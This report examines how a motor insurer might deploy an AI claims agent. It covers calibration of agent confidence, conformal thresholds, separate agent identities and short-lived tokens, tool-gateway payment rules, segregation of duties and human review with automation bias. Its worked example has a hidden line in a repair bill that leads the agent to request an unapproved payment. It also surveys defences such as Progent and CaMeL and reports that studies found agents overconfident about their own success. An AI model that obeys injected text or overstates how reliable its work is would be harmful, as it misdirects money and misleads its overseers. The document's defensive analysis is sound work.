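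*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents overestimated how often their work was correct and were poor at telling successes from failures. Three models attempted 100 software tasks, and the same models then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex gave an average estimate of 73%, but only 35% of the work was correct. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against an actual 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. The models rated a success higher than a failure only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A statistical correction almost eliminated GPT-5.2-Codex's average overconfidence but did not improve its ability to rank successes above failures.

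Those models are about a year old. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested newer ones on work closer to the insurer's. The test had 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, each asked three times. When the folder held only relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol rated its confidence at 90 or more out of 100 for all 123 answers, and 83% were right. If people had reviewed only answers rated below 90, they would have missed all 21 errors.

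The same rule would have worked much better for Anthropic's Fable 5. A reviewer who checked only the answers it rated below 90 would have read 26, a fifth of the total, and seen 8 of its 13 errors. The true gaps are probably smaller for both models, because Sánchez later found that the grading software had marked some correct answers wrong. Even so, the insurer evidently can't assume that a threshold tuned for one model will suit another.

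Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how this difference affects the amount of human review needed. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records and sent the less confident answers to a person. Working alone, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed a person to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%, or 96 fewer reviews per 1,000 cases. A target of 76% would be far too low for payments, and a target of 99% would presumably require people to review many more cases.

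How useful a confidence score is also depends on when the software asks for it. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on research tasks that took many steps. At the end of the tasks, the models' confidence was higher for a success than for a failure about 85% of the time. Halfway through, no signal tested did better than 60%, mainly because the agents kept switching from one line of search to another. The insurer can use a late score for payments, since the gateway can ask for it after the agent has read the file and before the money moves. A late score is less useful for earlier actions in the same task, such as a change of status.

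Good confidence scores for single steps don't necessarily combine into a good score for the whole task, because an early error can make later ones more likely. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) prove this with a counterexample in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. In their experiments with four models, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

A developer who skips the scores and tells the agent to ask when it is unsure is accepting an unknown threshold. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models by giving them the accuracy of a prediction and letting them choose between acting and asking a person. Some models became as likely to act as to ask at only 53% accuracy, while others still usually asked at over 90%. Neither a model's size nor its maker predicted its threshold. GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices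 rose from 65% to 87% when it was told what an error would cost and given more time to reason. But the insurer gains little by having a model compare two costs, because ordinary software can do that without a mistake, and the harder task is estimating the probability of an error.

Training may make an agent's confidence more accurate. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for predicting whether its whole task would succeed, and the average gap between its confidence and the results fell from 42 points to under 12. The tasks took place in simulated environments, and even a 12-point gap is far too wide to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Smaller models seem to be more overconfident to begin with. In *Blind Spots* (2026), all the models overestimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks, and on one set of tasks the overestimate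 ranged from 13 points for GLM-5.2 to 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools such as web search systematically made agents overconfident, so access to information doesn't necessarily make an agent more cautious.

A second model from another company could check the agent, and doubts from either would count. Sánchez's results suggest this helps less than one might hope, because models from six companies tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their failures was 0.43 under the original grading and 0.21 under a revised one, where zero would mean the failures were unrelated.

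For now, letting an agent's doubt trigger a review is better than letting its confidence waive one. If the agent is needlessly unsure about a £640 payment, the insurer wastes £6 on a review. If a confident agent could bypass the £1,000 limit, one mistake might cost the insurer the entire payment.

### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction and a later extension, conformal risk control, can use past cases with known correct answers to turn even a poorly calibrated score into a threshold with a guarantee. The insurer would take checked payments, count how many wrong ones would pass at each possible threshold, and choose the most permissive threshold that keeps errors within a chosen limit.

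*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the separate fields of an agent's request, such as the account and the amount. The calculation adds one to the number of errors that would pass, as a margin for the next unseen case, and divides by the number of past cases plus one. For n cases, the result is at least 1/(n + 1), even if no errors pass. The insurer's agent already gets only 1% of payments wrong, so an error budget of 1% would achieve almost nothing. To guarantee 0.1%, the insurer would need at least 999 checked payments and a threshold that stopped every wrong one among them.

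The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which roughly means that new cases come from the same mix as the old ones. A new invoice form, a model update or a fraudster who keeps trying until something gets through could break this assumption. Rahman and colleagues claim a formal guarantee only where the assumption holds or after they have recalibrated the threshold on fresh data. Conformal risk control also needs a loss that has an upper bound and moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, according to *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026). The £1,000 limit on unreviewed payments provides the upper bound.

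Even a valid guarantee covers only the average error rate, which can hide a much higher rate in some kinds of case. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact guarantees for each kind of case are generally impossible with a limited sample. In Rahman and colleagues' data, fields that decide where an action goes, such as a payee's account, made up about 12% of all fields, so an overall error budget of 1% could permit an error rate of about 8% in those fields if every error fell there.

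One proposed solution is to set a separate threshold and error budget for each type of field. With a 1% budget for fields that determine where an action goes, errors in those fields stayed at or below 0.3% across six models. But passwords and other credentials appeared at most 22 times in the data for any one test, too few to certify that their error rate would stay within 1%. The method also limited the agents' useful work on harmless requests, for which they scored only 9% to 15%, even though the detector in that test could see the attacker's text, which a real detector could not.

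## How are an agent's access rights limited?

A £1,000 payment limit protects the motor insurer only if its claims agent cannot make payments that bypass it. If the agent's login can also write directly to the table of payments, one database command can create a payment of any size. The insurer therefore has to decide what the agent can access before relying on any threshold.

### Shared accounts and borrowed logins

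Developers often give a new agent an existing login. This may be an employee's own login or a service account, which is a login for software that several programs may share.

At the insurer, one service account might serve the overnight payment run, the program that prints letters and the fraud team's reports. The account needs enough permissions for all three, so an agent that shares it can read fraud files unrelated to its task, which violates least privilege. Sharing the account also makes actions hard to attribute. If a garage's bank details change at 14:02, the log records only the shared account, so an investigator cannot tell from it which of the four programs made the change.

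If an agent uses an employee's login, the log records the agent's actions as the employee's. Suppose a claims handler called Priya lends the agent her login. Her manager could blame her for a payment she never saw, and she could blame the agent for one she made herself. Security specialists want non-repudiation, which means proof of who authorised a transaction that is strong enough to stop that person from denying it later, and a borrowed login removes that proof.

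*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST blames excessive permissions on the pressure to show quick results. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes a US consumer credit business where the system for managing logins had no procedure for an agent with one limited task, so developers instead used service accounts with far too many permissions. Access reviews then found permissions that no job role could justify, which was an adverse audit finding even though no one had misused them.

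The problem seems to be common. *The Integrator Advantage* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish the activity of people from that of AI agents. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that companies have more than 80 software identities for every human one. That count includes access tokens and automated workflows, many of which presumably involve no AI, but it suggests that companies are adding agents to a set of identities they already struggle to keep track of.

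### A separate identity and a named owner

The insurer can start by giving the claims agent a login that no person or other program uses. It can then record the agent in a register, along with its purpose, tools, permissions, model and instruction versions, and the employee responsible for it. Koch and Wellbrock suggest a one-page charter that also lists forbidden actions and explains how to shut the agent down. They have not tested their conceptual framework in a company.

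If an agent's named owner leaves the organization and nobody replaces her, the agent keeps making payments with no one responsible for it. Suspending the agent automatically would delay 1,000 payments a day, so it makes more sense to require a new owner before the personnel department closes the old owner's account.

The insurer may run 40 copies of the agent at once. The copies can share one set of permissions, but each needs its own ID number in the records so that an investigator can tell a faulty copy from the other 39.

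### A credential that expires with the task

Many agents use an API key to prove they are allowed to use a service. Like the token at PocketOS, the key is a password for programs. NIST points out that such a key doesn't show who is using it, and it often gives access to everything the service offers. Developers also leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs.

Kurtz and Krawiecka describe an alternative called just-in-time access, which gives an agent a permission when a task needs it and removes the permission when the task ends. An agent that holds no permissions between tasks has "zero standing privilege". At the insurer, a claim for a £385 windscreen repair could go like this:

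1. The insurer's work queue, an ordinary program, assigns claim 4471 to copy 17 of the claims agent.
2. A credential service looks the agent up in the register and issues a signed token. The token names the agent, the copy and the claim. It allows the agent to read that file, add notes, make one payment and mark the claim as paid, and it expires in ten minutes.
3. The application around the model attaches the token to each request. The model never sees it.
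4. The tool gateway checks the signature, the expiry time and the claim number before it does anything else.
5. Once the agent has marked the claim as paid, or after ten minutes, the token stops working.

The work queue has to determine which claim the agent's token covers. If the agent could get a token for any claim it named, a malicious email might cause it to name a different one.

If the insurer has 200,000 claims on file, a thief who copies a permanent key can read all of them until somebody notices. Copying the token for claim 4471 would only let the thief read that file for a few minutes and, at worst, pay the right garage £385 early. NIST recommends a further protection called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires whoever presents the token to prove that they also hold a separate secret key, so a stolen token is useless on its own.

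Despite these benefits, the credential service adds a new point of failure. If it goes down for an hour, about 125 payments have to wait. A token will also expire while its claim waits for a person's decision. The application then needs a new token, and the gateway should check the claim again because the facts may have changed.

### Recording who delegated what

Agents can pass work to other agents. The claims agent might send photographs of the damage to a second agent that estimates repair costs. If the claims agent handed over its own token, the second agent could also make the payment. Instead, the credential service can issue a narrower token that allows the second agent to view the photographs on claim 4471 for three minutes. Each handover can reduce the permissions but never add to them. NIST mentions a specification called Transaction Tokens, which is intended to carry this information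 along a chain of people and agents.

The insurer should also record the chain of approvals and delegations: Priya approved the bill, the head of claims authorised the agent to pay approved bills, the queue assigned the claim to copy 17, and copy 17 asked another agent to look at the photographs. The insurer can then log that the agent paid based on Priya's approval, rather than that Priya paid. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that companies rarely verify such chains cryptographically or make anyone explicitly responsible for them.

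### Narrow tools

A token that names one claim is hard to enforce if the agent's tool can run any database query. One query could raise the approved sum on a claim, delete a note or copy every policyholder's address, and the gateway would have to determine each query's effect from its text. Calls are much easier to check if the tool only pays approved bills and accepts only a claim number and a bill number.

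Even a narrow tool can give an agent too much access. If the claims agent's tool for changing a claim's status accepts any status, the agent can mark a claim "approved" and then pay it. It would be acting as both maker and checker, using two tools that look reasonable separately. The insurer can prevent this by restricting the status tool to changing "approved" to "paid", and only after the payment system confirms the payment.

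*AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025) applies the same idea to medicine. Its hypothetical diagnostic agent can read health records but cannot alter them or issue prescriptions, and the agent's keys work only for de-identified patient data and approved medical databases.

Narrow tools take more programming. Whenever the insurer wants the agent to do something new, someone has to build, test and approve another tool. A developer with a deadline may be tempted to add one general tool instead.

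### A gateway rule for payments

The insurer's tool gateway could apply this rule. Pay a bill only if:

1. The token is genuine and unexpired, and it names this agent and this claim.
2. An employee approved the bill.
3. The insurer has not already paid it.
4. The payee's bank details have not changed in the past seven days.
5. The payment is within the agent's limits on single payments and hourly totals.

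If condition 1, 2 or 3 fails, the gateway refuses the payment. If only condition 4 or 5 fails, it holds the payment for a person to review. The gateway takes the amount, the payee and the account number from the claims system, and ignores anything the model writes about them.

Suppose the windscreen bill on claim 4471 contains a hidden line saying to approve and pay claim 4502 as well. The same garage submitted claim 4502, which the fraud team is investigating. The agent wrongly treats the line as an instruction and requests both payments.

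| Condition | Claim 4471 | Claim 4502 |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Valid for this claim | Fails: the token names claim 4471 |
| Approval | Priya approved the bill on Monday | Fails: nobody has approved it |
| Earlier payment | None | None |
| Bank details | Unchanged for 14 months | Unchanged for 14 months |
| Amount | £385, within the limits | £720, within the limits |
| Decision | Pay | Refuse |

The payment limits alone would have allowed both payments. The gateway blocks the one on claim 4502 without having to identify the hidden line as an attack or even read the bill. It should then pass the case to an employee and end the agent's session, so that the agent can't look for another way to make the payment.

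Guda and colleagues describe a similar procedure. Their gateway checks whether the agent may use the tool, whether the data may go to an outside service, and whether the agent is relying on a current policy. It records each request before the tool runs, so there is a record of the attempt even after a crash halfway through.

Their guarantees hold only if every request passes through the gateway. At the insurer, the payment database would have to accept only the gateway's login, not the agent's. Attackers would then have more reason to steal the gateway's login. Anyone who can edit the five conditions can also authorise almost anything, so a second person needs to approve changes to them.

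The rule also depends on Priya's approval being correct. If the garage replaced a stone-chipped windscreen unnecessarily and she approved the bill, all five conditions hold and the insurer pays.

### Segregation of duties and Sarbanes-Oxley

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, applies to companies with shares listed in the United States. Section 404 requires managers to assess each year whether the company's controls over financial reporting are effective, and larger companies also need an outside auditor's opinion on those controls. Under the SEC's rules, the controls must give reasonable assurance that the company records its transactions properly and spends money only as its managers have authorised.

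If the insurer were listed in New York, its claims agent would come under these rules, even though none of its tools is labelled as an accounting tool. Closing a claim releases the money the insurer has set aside to pay it. If the agent wrongly closed 20 claims a day, each with £3,000 set aside, and the people approving the closures missed the mistake, the insurer would understate what it owes by £3.78 million by the end of a quarter with 63 working days.

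The Act contains no rules specifically for AI agents, but an auditor who applied the usual tests to an agent that posts accounting entries would probably look for these controls:

- The agent prepares significant entries and a different party posts them.
- It cannot create a supplier and also pay that supplier, or reopen a past accounting period.
- Its permissions go through the same regular reviews as employees' permissions.
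- No one can change its instructions, its model or the gateway's rules alone.

A company has a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that its controls would miss a material error. An auditor can report a material weakness without finding a false entry. An agent with unexplained permission to post entries could therefore contribute to a material weakness even if it had never used that permission.

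A company might try to satisfy the first of these controls with two agents, one to prepare entries and the other to approve them. If they have separate logins and neither can do the other's job, an intruder can do less with one stolen credential. This separation protects much less against mistakes if both agents run on the same model.

At an error rate of 1%, the claims agent gets ten payments wrong each day. An independent checker that catches 80% of errors would leave two. But if six of the ten errors come from misreading the policy, and the checker misreads it the same way, it catches none of those six and 80% of the other four, leaving about seven. A prompt injection that works on the agent may well work on the checker too if both read the same bill. Using a model from another company helps less than one might expect, since Sánchez found that models from six companies tended to fail on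 the same questions.

The checks are more independent if they rely on different evidence. A checking agent could read the original bill instead of the first agent's summary, or ordinary software could compare the bill with the garage's agreed prices. The two agents also need different administrators, because a person who can rewrite both sets of instructions can complete the whole process alone.

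### Health records and a fleet of nine agents

The Security Rule under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, allows only people and "software programs" with access rights to access electronic patient data, so its wording already covers agents. It also requires a unique name or number for each user, which a shared login can't provide, and a way to record activity in systems that hold that data.

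*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) applies the rule to nine agents at a healthcare technology company whose subsidiaries serve hospital networks. The agents run on OpenClaw, which lets them execute commands and edit their own instructions. An audit on 11 March 2026 found 12 API keys in one agent's startup file. It also found two cases in which any program on the same machine could read an agent's stored credentials, and a cloud service key in another agent's startup file. The company fixed all four of these serious problems that day, but less serious ones, involving tokens scattered through two agents' working folders, were still open when Maiti wrote the paper.

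Maiti's design has four layers:

- A sandbox separates each agent from the rest of the computer.
- A small program beside the agent holds its keys. The agent sends this program a request without a key, and the program adds the key and forwards the request.
- Network rules let each agent connect only to a short list of addresses.
- Labels in the prompt tell the model which text comes from outsiders and should not count as instructions.

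The sandbox adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new connection, which is little compared with the 500 to 3,000 milliseconds the model takes to respond. Maiti calls the labels the most brittle layer because they work only if the model follows them. An attacker who controls the agent can't steal the key from the key-holding program, but can still send requests through it and do whatever the agent is allowed to do. For example, if the agent may write to GitHub, the attacker may be able to leak patient data there.

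The paper provides better evidence of the problem than of the solution. Maiti's abstract describes the four layers as deployed, but the main text calls the full design the "current migration target". The abstract claims coverage of all eleven failure patterns from an earlier study of OpenClaw agents, while the main text claims nine, including one that is helpful cooperation between agents, which needed no defence. Maiti matched the controls to the patterns on paper and gives no results from repeating the attacks. He founded a technology company, nFactor, which may give him a commercial interest in the subject.

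The company used another agent, Tony, to run the audit. Tony can log in to all nine machines, which makes it the most valuable target in the fleet, but it cannot alter the logs of its own actions. Maiti suggests that future designs could split scanning and repairs between two separately authorised systems. An attacker who took over the scanner could then find exposed keys but not change any settings.

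### Experiments with permissions outside the model

Two research projects in 2025 tested whether software outside the model could contain prompt injections. Both used AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as banking, travel and office work, with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads.

Shi and colleagues built Progent, which works much like the insurer's gateway. Developers write rules about which tools an agent may call and with what inputs, and ordinary code enforces them. The first version cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 41.2% to 2.2%, and a revised version reported 0%. The researchers found that agents still completed nearly as many tasks. They also had a language model write rules from the user's request, which saves work, but a mistake by that model can give the agent access it shouldn't have.

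CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, changes the agent itself by splitting its work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads the untrusted material but has no tools, so a line hidden in a repair bill can't add a step to the program. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against a policy before every action.

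CaMeL completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with this protection, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The guarantee covers the agent's actions and the movement of data, but not the truth of what the agent reads. If a garage pads a bill by £200, CaMeL can record that the figure came from the garage, but it can't detect that the figure is wrong.

Later work strengthened the case for fixed rules but also gave reason to doubt low reported attack rates. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tailored attacks to each of 12 published defences, and most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time. Those defences relied on prompts, special training or attack detectors, and did not include Progent or CaMeL. But Progent's figures could also be worse against attackers who had studied its rules.

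Strict rules can still frequently interrupt agents with open-ended work, as they did in Waghmare and Sufi's 2026 test. They should interrupt the claims agent much less, because it has only a handful of tools and handles most claims in the same order. Its designers can therefore write rules that it rarely breaks when handling an honest claim.

### Signed payment mandates

A gateway protects a company from its own agent. When a customer's agent makes a purchase, the seller and the bank also need evidence that the customer agreed to it. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to provide that evidence through mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what the customer has authorised.

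If the customer is present, she signs a cart mandate that lists the exact goods and price. If she wants the agent to buy something later, she signs an intent mandate that sets conditions, such as "renew my car insurance in March if it costs less than £600". A separate payment mandate shows the bank or card network that an agent took part. If anyone changes a signed mandate, the signature no longer matches.

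More than 60 organisations backed AP2 at its launch, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. This shows interest, but a company can support a protocol without processing payments through it. The FCA's questions to firms about such payments indicated that acceptance was still unsettled in November 2026.

A valid signature proves that someone with the customer's key approved a particular text, but not that she read it, that a thief didn't have her phone, or that the agent made a good choice within her conditions. An agent could renew her insurance for £590 with an excess she can't afford and still satisfy the mandate.

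The insurer could use the same technique for its own payments. When Priya approves a bill, her computer could sign the claim number, payee, account and amount, and the payment system could reject any payment that does not match these signed details. An agent or intruder could then not redirect the money by changing the account after she approved the bill. The signature would not prevent payment of a forged bill that Priya had been fooled into approving, because it would still be valid.

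### The state of identity standards

Companies can do most of this with existing standards. NIST says these already make narrow, short-lived tokens possible. OAuth 2.0 lets a program obtain limited access to a service without the user's password, and SPIFFE gives each running program an identity that other programs can verify. On 15 September 2026, NIST (2026) announced final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse.

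Standards specifically for agents are at an earlier stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) proposed a project at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project would use commercially available products to build a demonstration for businesses and would publish a practical guide, according to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The proposal drew over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*.

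By mid-November the project still had no draft description. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which now uses "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI", lists a summary of the responses and invites further comments. In October, NIST followed its August post with a set of design principles, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

Industry groups are also working on how to limit agents' access. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025 and drew on it in its response to a NIST consultation (OpenID Foundation, 2026). The foundation's AuthZEN specification gives programs a standard way to check with a separate service whether an action is allowed, which could let a company use one set of rules for agents from several suppliers. The Coalition for Secure AI,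 an industry group, published its own guide, *Agentic Identity and Access Management*, in March 2026.

Agents that act for consumers are harder to identify than a company's own agents. NIST says a business has little or no control over a customer's agent, and may be unable to tell the agent from the customer if the customer has shared her password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is looking at credentials that would link an agent to its user, but NIST says this work is in its early phases.

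Agent identity also came up repeatedly at a recent San Francisco meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. An identifier that lets the insurer trace a payment could also let other companies track a customer's agent across websites. This is less of a concern for the insurer's own claims agent, but the insurer would have to decide how much it needs to know about an agent that a policyholder sends.

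## When should a human approve, and how well does approval work?

When the motor insurer's tool gateway holds a payment, the insurer needs an escalation route to someone who can judge the payment, even when the usual reviewer is ill or on holiday.

### An escalation route for one payment

Suppose a garage bills £2,400 for repairs after a collision. Priya has approved the bill, and the claims agent requests the payment. The gateway holds the payment because it exceeds the £1,000 limit. The insurer decided the remaining steps before it switched the agent on.

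| Question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| What triggers a review? | A payment of £1,000 or more, a recent change of bank details, doubt from the agent or a checking model, or a request that the gateway refused |
| Who receives it? | A reviewer on duty, picked at random, with authority up to £10,000 |
| What may the reviewer do? | Approve, reduce the amount, refuse, question the garage or suspend the agent |
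| How long does the reviewer have? | Four working hours |
| Who is next in line? | The team leader for another four hours, then the head of claims |
| What happens if nobody answers? | The money stays where it is, the claim stays open, and the policyholder gets a message about the delay |

Priya can't be the reviewer because she would be checking her own decision. Random assignment also makes it harder for a dishonest garage to get its bills to a friendly reviewer.

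Some designs call a person only after repeated refusals. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an auto mode in which a second AI model checks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may look for a safer method after a refusal. The software calls a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and ends the session if nobody answers. Retries make sense in programming because a task often has several acceptable solutions, but a claims agent has less reason to try again after the gateway refuses a payment.

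The reviewer needs to see four things:

- The proposed change: the payee, account and amount that the payment system will use.
- The evidence: the original bill, the photographs and the policy, as well as any summary by the agent.
- The effect: £2,400 would leave today and bring total spending on this claim to £3,900, for a car worth £3,500.
- The alternatives: pay part of the bill, send an engineer to inspect the car, or refuse.

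The line about the effect is most likely to stop this payment, because the bill looks normal until the reviewer compares the total with the value of the car. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such information helps. They asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an agent. Half the requests broke a restriction the user had set. For example, one request was to send an approved auditor a report that the agent had built from raw invoice data the user wanted to keep private. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

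| What the reviewer saw | Approved forbidden actions | Approved legitimate actions | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

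Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and the benefit of organising those facts around the effect is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last display cut wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the best display, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the forbidden actions.

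If the account or the amount changes after an approval, the gateway has to request approval again. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that approval requests should show whether the action is reversible, so that people don't treat all actions of the same type as equally risky.

### When nobody answers

For most writes, the agent should take no action if a reviewer doesn't respond. The insurer can make a delayed payment tomorrow, but may never recover a wrong one. If silence counted as consent, the agent would have the most freedom when reviewers were busiest or the office was shut, and a fraudster could take advantage by sending bills on a Friday evening. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when supervisors are unreachable.

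Waiting for approval can also cost money, however. Suppose the garage won't release the car until it receives the £2,400, and the insurer is paying £40 a day for a hire car. If the request arrives on Friday evening and waits three days, the delay adds £120 in hire charges. At the 1% error rate and 60% catch rate used to set the payment limit, reviewing this payment prevents an expected loss of only £14.40. The insurer would do better to have a reviewer on call at weekends, or to let the agent pay such bills without approval when the garage has a long clean record. The policyholder may also need the car for work, which neither figure includes.

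By default, protective actions should come first and human approval afterwards. If the fraud team's software flags a possible takeover of a garage's account, the system should pause payments to that garage immediately, then ask a person to review the pause. Staff can lift a mistaken pause in seconds. But an honest garage might struggle to pay its own staff if the pause lasted a week, so the pause also needs a deadline and a backup reviewer.

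The insurer therefore has to choose a default for each action in advance by comparing the harm of waiting with the harm of acting wrongly. It shouldn't leave this choice to the agent, because the agent would then decide when it needs permission.

### Before, during or after the action

A person can approve an action beforehand, watch the agent and intervene, or check its work later. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the weakness of each. Approval beforehand is the strongest control but also the slowest, and people start rubber-stamping when they have too many actions to approve. Live monitoring becomes less reliable as the person's attention fades. Later review can handle large volumes, but reviewers discover harm to individuals late.

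Approval in advance also needs the most staff. Each review costs £6, which pays for 12 minutes of a reviewer's time. About ten of those minutes go on the review itself, and the rest cover breaks and other work. A reviewer therefore spends about six hours of a working day reviewing and completes 36 reviews.

Each day, 120 payments reach the £1,000 limit. Reviewing them takes 20 hours, so the insurer needs four reviewers. If one is ill, the other three can review only 108 payments, and the remaining 12 wait until the next day. Claim closures that need approval would add to this work.

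Reviewing all 1,000 payments would take about 167 hours and 28 reviewers. Reviewing the 880 smaller payments would cost £5,280 a day and prevent about £2,110 of losses.

One person monitoring the agent live could watch its payments but not judge them, because it makes one every 29 seconds over an eight-hour day and each involves several steps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents that operated websites. They had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and they tended to miss manipulative features outside the agent's path. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, which prevented some harm but also ended harmless work.

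*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises another comparison of ways to supervise such agents. In that comparison, the choice of method had more effect on how many problematic actions people faced than on how well they corrected them. A human monitor at the insurer would probably be more useful watching totals, such as closures per hour, with software to raise the alarm and a button to stop the agent.

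Checking a sample afterwards is a good way to find repeated errors, although it can't stop a payment. Suppose staff check 50 of the 880 smaller payments each day. This takes eight hours and 20 minutes, so five reviewers could handle both the sample and the approvals. At the usual error rate, they would find one wrong payment about every three days. If the agent misread a new policy wording and got one payment in five wrong, the day's sample would contain about ten errors, of which the reviewers would find about six. The insurer would learn of the fault within a day or two instead of at the end of the month.

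The insurer can use all three: approval for large payments, monitoring of the totals, and samples of everything else.

### How often do people catch a machine's mistakes?

The insurer's calculations assume that reviewers catch 60% of errors. Automation bias could make the real figure much lower.

One of the largest effects comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The experimenters chose the errors, so the experiment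 measures how people respond to bad advice, but not how often a real product gives it.

Training doesn't seem to stop people from being misled by AI errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning when the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points.

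Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. They changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected their own mistakes 29 times. The rate of changing to a wrong judgement must be higher when the advice was wrong, since the 560 assessments include cases where it was right. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

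The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels. They were less likely to correct a mistake when doing so took extra effort. If the insurer's screen lets a reviewer approve with one click but requires a long form to refuse, the form discourages refusals.

Some evidence also points against a large effect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment at a selective college, found that a more favourable computer score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, or experts on tasks that didn't match their jobs. When experts did something close to their real work, the evidence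 for automation bias was much weaker or absent.

The insurer's reviewers are experts doing their real work, which is encouraging, but a good agent may make them less attentive. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argued that people have less reason to make an effort as AI improves, so a better system can lead to worse results from the person and the AI together. In an experiment with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 CVs, he found that better AI reduced their effort. Each of the insurer's four reviewers would see about 30 payments a day and only one real error every three or four days, so a reviewer who approved every payment would nearly always be right.

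### What people approve when agents ask

The largest body of data on approving agents' actions comes from programmers. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of its permission requests. By August the figure had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are for safe, routine commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

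Anthropic tested whether people noticed a dangerous permission request. A research company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen 50 or more requests.

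Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the same commands, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers stopped only six that it allowed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

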